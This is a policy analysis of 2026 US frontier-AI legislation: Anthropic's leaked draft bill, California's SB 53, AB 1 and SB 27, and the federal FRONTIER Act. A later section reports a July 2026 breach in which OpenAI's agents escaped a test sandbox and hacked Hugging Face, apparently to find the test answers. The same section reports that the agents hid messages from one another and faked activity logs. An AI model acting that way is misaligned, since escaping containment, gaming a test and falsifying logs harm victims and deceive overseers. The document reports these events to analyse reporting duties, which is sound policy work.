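The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that officials might abuse the power, but thought the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards. He reasoned in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that some frontier AI mistakes might be impossible to undo. Cimino had compared the proposed procedure with existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company.

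That procedure suggests a compromise in which the law lets a judge restrict a model for a few days on Commerce's evidence alone, then hold a full hearing for both sides. Officials would still need a court's approval to act, but the public would not have to wait weeks for protection.

### The provisions critics liked and the promised revision

Critics also approved of parts of the draft. Hashim thought its provisions on company security, automated AI research, and containment failures (in which a model escapes the systems meant to confine it) improved on the FRONTIER Act. Cimino said the draft also left room for state laws on whistleblowers and children, preserved state common law on liability, and favored the states where the wording was ambiguous.

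After several days of criticism, Cimino said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He wanted to make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". The second role may be narrower than it sounds. It would let a state require a company to have a working off switch, but ordering the company to use it is a different power, which Cimino did not promise to give back to the states.

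He was less definite about the other criticisms. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model cannot be so high that the government never uses the power. He also thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", but he did not propose a new number or standard of proof.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the draft on 7 December, after Bullock wrote that people should now judge the company by its actions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he described the document as less than a formal bill and said he had not read it. He admitted that his staff had exceeded their task by turning concepts into a complete document, and that the preemption language was too broad. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reports in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) that he would have read every word of a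 serious bill twice, as he had with SB 1047, and spent weeks in Washington.

This account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the policies in the draft. It also does not remove the draft's influence, because congressional offices working on AI legislation had asked for the text, and a bill from a leading developer can become the starting point for their negotiations even if its chief executive never read it. Amodei also said that Anthropic had pushed in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for laws stronger than SB 53. The draft's preemption clause could have overridden much of what those laws required. Anthropic had not published a revised text when he wrote.

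### Amodei's November proposals

In late November, between the leak and his admission, Amodei had outlined much stronger legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Cimino had said in October that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing AI development were too new for the draft. Three differences stand out:

| Subject | Leaked draft | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|
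| Outside checks | Periodic evaluation by registered evaluators | Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs |
| Stopping a model | Court order against release or use | Government power to block risky training |
| AI that helps build AI | Some provisions on automated research | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

Blocking training would let the government act months earlier, before anyone could steal the finished model or use it inside the company. The waiting period would give evaluators time to study a model before it sped up work on its successor. EconoTimes reports that Amodei opposed a unilateral pause by the industry but thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined.

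The November proposals will be easier to judge once someone writes them as statutory text, because an outline can contain bigger promises than a bill without settling the details. "Government power to block risky training" could describe an order that takes effect immediately, or a petition like the one in the leaked draft. Anthropic promised surgical preemption in its June framework, but its staff still wrote a clause that Amodei later called too broad.

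The proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". This is regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for instance by imposing costs that only the largest can afford. Sacks also warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more, EconoTimes reports. After Amodei's December post, some social media users accused him of trying to suppress open models that compete with Anthropic's.

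Whether this criticism is right depends on the clause. A costly evaluation would burden a small developer more than Anthropic, so a bill without a size test could protect the leaders. But the waiting period would first delay the company with the strongest new model, often Anthropic, and give its rivals 60 to 90 days to catch up. The leaked draft fits the charge of regulatory capture better than the November outline, because it would let developers choose lenient evaluators while protecting them from stricter state laws.

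### What the elections changed

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, pro-safety groups had done well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

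Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, its senior Democrat, would normally take over, which would strengthen her demand for tests by the national laboratories. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before the old Congress ends on 3 January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That would give them an easy opportunity to restore the draft's whistleblower protections or delay preemption until the federal duties begin.

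The result also gave Republicans who want preemption a reason to settle in the lame-duck session, before they lose control of the committees, and gave Democrats a reason to wait. But Democrats will almost certainly still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto a bill he dislikes. Companies that want relief from state laws may be best placed to persuade Republicans to compromise.

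Transformer had noted in May that stronger state laws mean giving up more in that compromise. A federal bill that only matched SB 53 would have seemed a reasonable trade in 2025, but after Illinois added audits, the same bill would have meant losing them.

### California's December bills

California's legislature opened its new session on 7 December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, that day, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) names Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of both bills. Bauer-Kahan's official page on AB 1, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), lists only Encode AI and the Secure AI Project as co-sponsors.

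AB 1 would require developers to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, before using a model internally or releasing it. It would also have the state assign evaluators to large frontier developers and would strengthen whistleblower protections. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies.

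These provisions would restore and strengthen much of what legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025. State assignment would also fix a weakness of the Illinois audits, since a company could no longer replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. An amendment that changed just one word, from "assigned by the state" to "approved by the state", could again let companies choose the most lenient firm on the state's list.

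SB 27 would go further by regulating how fast companies develop AI. Developers would publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing among risk reduction, research and development, and serving customers. The emergency office could limit the share spent on frontier research, set a minimum share for risk reduction, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research.

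Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for research, 30,000 for customers and 10,000 for risk reduction. If the office capped research at 50 percent and required 15 percent for risk reduction, the company would have to move 10,000 chips out of research, at least 5,000 of them to risk reduction. It could use the rest for customers. Enforcement would depend on the definitions of research and risk reduction, because a company could relabel some of its research as safety work.

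Mowshowitz (2026), *RTFB*, endorsed AB 1 and SB 27, though he expected legislators to fix technical problems in AB 1. He wrote that he would not have supported a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, when he would have worried more about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He also noted SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium, and SB 13, which he believed would build on AB 1. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, invited people to suggest improvements to AB 1 and SB 27.

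White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that legislative work begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Both bills would give the emergency office difficult technical work, so their cost could send them to the suspense file. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign whatever passes.

Federal preemption could remove different parts of each bill. Newsweek compared the bills with the June draft of the Great American AI Act, whose frontier-model provisions the FRONTIER Act had already replaced. The FRONTIER Act preempts state rules on third-party assessment, so it would probably override AB 1's state-assigned evaluators. It might also override SB 27's monthly reports. The computing limits and emergency orders do not clearly fall within the act's three preempted subjects, though a court might find that the orders conflict with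 the federal suspension power. Anthropic's leaked draft would have blocked emergency orders based on catastrophic risk. The revision that Cimino described might preserve California's standards for evaluators, but not necessarily the state's power to suspend a model.

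## What the amended laws have done in practice

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's start on 1 January 2027, so the evidence covers less than a year in one state, and California keeps much of it confidential. A watchdog group has publicly accused one developer of breaking SB 53. State officials have concluded that the act did not require a report of the year's best-known incident, a July break-in by OpenAI's agents. The attorney general does not appear to have announced a fine or lawsuit under the act.

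### Frameworks and reports on new models

The leading developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so a framework published in 2026 is weak evidence that the law worked. The law may matter more when a company changes its framework, because the company must then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the latest index of nine AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 allows such changes if companies disclose them. Some of the changes may predate the law.

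The quality of reports on new models is harder to judge, because the act requires so little. A developer below the revenue threshold can comply with half a page of basic facts about each model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, but the act sets no standard for how detailed the summaries must be. A long and candid report may therefore reflect a company's usual practice more than its legal duty.

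It is also uncertain how many models the act covers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that no company had met the bill's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the computing threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

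In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because the act only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. The group also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. If the unclear rules were in OpenAI's own plan, the state would have a difficult case, because SB 53 does not penalize ambiguity. The audits that legislators removed from the bill in September 2025 would have identified unclear passages, though only from 2030.

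The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but it seems to have published no finding since. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January over sexualized images, so it was willing to act quickly when an AI product had visibly hurt people.

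### Two studies of the laws

John Bailey compared the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026). He concluded that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

A Carnegie Endowment report from November offers guidance to officials implementing SB 53 and similar laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They argue that California's early choices, such as how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort incident reports, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They also conclude that California must strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

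Several of the Carnegie report's contributors have ties to the law or to the companies it covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group behind SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Another member of the writing group now works for California's emergency office. The group is more likely to sympathize with the law than oppose it, so its concern about incident information is somewhat more credible. Neither study could use a public count of violations or incident reports, because none exists.

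### What California keeps confidential

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal where developers can confidentially report critical safety incidents and submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, these incident reports and summaries are exempt from public-records requests, as are employees' reports to the attorney general. The public therefore cannot find out how many incidents companies have reported, how many employees have complained, or whether every large developer has submitted its summaries.

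Legislators have not learned much more. At the August hearing, seven months after the act took effect, Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, whether the portal had received any reports. He answered that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents, but did not say how many reports it had received. He also said that after those incidents the office had begun briefing developers on their reporting duties, and that it was still establishing its operating procedures.

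The first official figures are due on 1 January 2027, when the emergency office must begin giving the legislature and governor annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Both must anonymize and aggregate the information. Because so few companies are covered, the emergency office may struggle to describe even two or three incidents without revealing which companies were involved, and it may publish little more than a total.

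### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment with no access to the internet. Without instructions from any human, AI agents running on the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test.

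Hugging Face said the hacking took place from 9 to 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI reportedly did not know about the breach until that disclosure (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

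The most important facts for the reporting laws are that nobody was hurt and the known financial harm was limited. The agents may also have deceived OpenAI. According to Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The table applies five texts to the breach. It assumes that at least one of the models involved was trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the final state laws and the federal bill don't cover models trained with less compute.

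| Text | Words that decide the answer | Report required? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 text | Deception to get around controls, with no further test of risk; loss of control that damages property | Probably | 15 days |
| SB 53 as enacted | Deception that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"; loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | Doubtful; the state says no | 15 days |
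| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Doubtful; starts in 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Doubtful; starts in 2027 | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Any "loss of control", a term the bill does not define | Probably; not enacted | 72 hours |

Whether the three state laws required the incident to be reported depends on the deception clause, because the other three kinds of critical safety incident all require harm that did not occur. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each element of the clause and says the models might have used deception against OpenAI, but might also just have used every available means to finish the task. At the time, nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood report, published a month later, makes deception much easier to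 establish because of its finding about faked logs.

The clause also exempts behavior during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". That exemption probably does not apply to OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to find out whether models would deceive the company or attack a real business. KQED described the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exemption is narrower than that.

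The last element, that the breach demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the most doubtful. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach too remote from a mass-casualty or billion-dollar disaster, and noted that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible harm to some degree. But SB 53 lists cyberattacks without human oversight and escape from a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents had done both. A cautious company could reasonably have filed a report, though a company that didn't file one has a respectable defense.

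Snow told the August hearing that the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, but he did not say which one. Bauer-Kahan said a loss of control counts only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but under the enacted clause, bodily injury to one person is enough. The breach does not meet that lower threshold either. After the METR and Redwood report, a spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the act was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

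The July 2025 text would have avoided most of this argument, because its deception clause did not require a greater risk of catastrophe. Its loss-of-control clause might also have applied, although lawyers could dispute whether the cost of cleaning up a hacked system counts as property damage.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's best defense would be that it never lost control in the legal sense. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the hearing that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings. He said the company considers factors such as whether a model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. OpenAI could argue that the agents were pursuing their objective, since they were trying to pass the test they had been set, but the containment factor helps it little because Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

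Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations. Anthropic's Kyla Guru testified that the models had not escaped from anything. An outside evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake, and the models had been told they had no internet access. It is unclear, even under the FRONTIER Act, whether a developer has lost control of a model that uses a connection left open for it. Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. If she meant the term as SB 53 defines it, the law only encourages a report on that case, whereas the July 2025 text probably covered it.

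### Whom the companies told

KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them or giving dates. Lindsay testified that the company had also shared lessons with the US and British government institutes that test AI models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

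None of this shows that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. Snow described the companies' accounts as public disclosures made without any reporting obligation.

The deadlines would have made some difference. If OpenAI first had reason to suspect its own agents on 16 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 19 July and a 15-day deadline on 31 July. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, two days after the first date and ten days before the second. The 72 hours might have started a day or more later, because OpenAI first had to connect the attack to its own test.

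### Investigations since the breach

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into OpenAI. He said he was watching the wider industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. SB 53 is not on that list. Bonta also has a binding agreement from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring that includes security commitments, and a breach of it may be easier to prove than a failure to report. A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

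SB 53 could still apply to the breach because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which must cover internal use of models. If OpenAI promised a safeguard for this kind of test in its framework and then left it out, Bonta could seek a penalty of up to $1 million without showing that anyone had been hurt.

The METR and Redwood report cannot settle that question. OpenAI limited the researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Bonta can demand evidence on both subjects in an investigation, but an outside group has to accept the company's terms.

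### Effects of the amendments and of voluntary disclosure

The narrower definition of an incident is the clearest case of an amendment changing an outcome under SB 53. Legislators added a catastrophic-risk requirement to the deception clause in September 2025, and less than a year later officials treated a breach by uncontrolled agents as not covered by the act.

The state probably lost little information about this breach as a result. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. OpenAI published more than that. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the company's promised account of the breach would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

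But voluntary disclosure worked here partly because the victim had already gone public. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and SB 53 did not cover it. A duty to report is most useful for incidents like this one, which a company can keep to itself. If the May activity involved deception, the state could have received a report under the July 2025 text of SB 53 weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

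The July 2025 text would also have required OpenAI to tell the attorney general when a model first reached one of the company's own danger thresholds. In August, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Because OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily, removing the duty made no visible difference here, but it would matter for a developer that preferred to keep such a result private.

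In New York, the later start date had a larger effect than the new wording. The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act was due to take effect in March 2026. It would have required OpenAI to report the breach if the breach counted as a serious failure of safety controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor's rewrite delayed the start to January 2027, so no New York duty applied in July.

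The audits cut from SB 53 were not due until 2030, but those in SB 1047 would have begun in 2026. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would also have covered the breach. He may be right, but the bill's final text counted only incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53.

The breach has increased pressure to amend SB 53 again. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported on 22 August that OpenAI wanted the act to "be amended to expand safeguards". On 4 September, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked AI companies to agree on a voluntary safety pact (*Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, KTVU, 2026). The Assembly's privacy committee scheduled a review of the act's results for 27 October. On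 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight.
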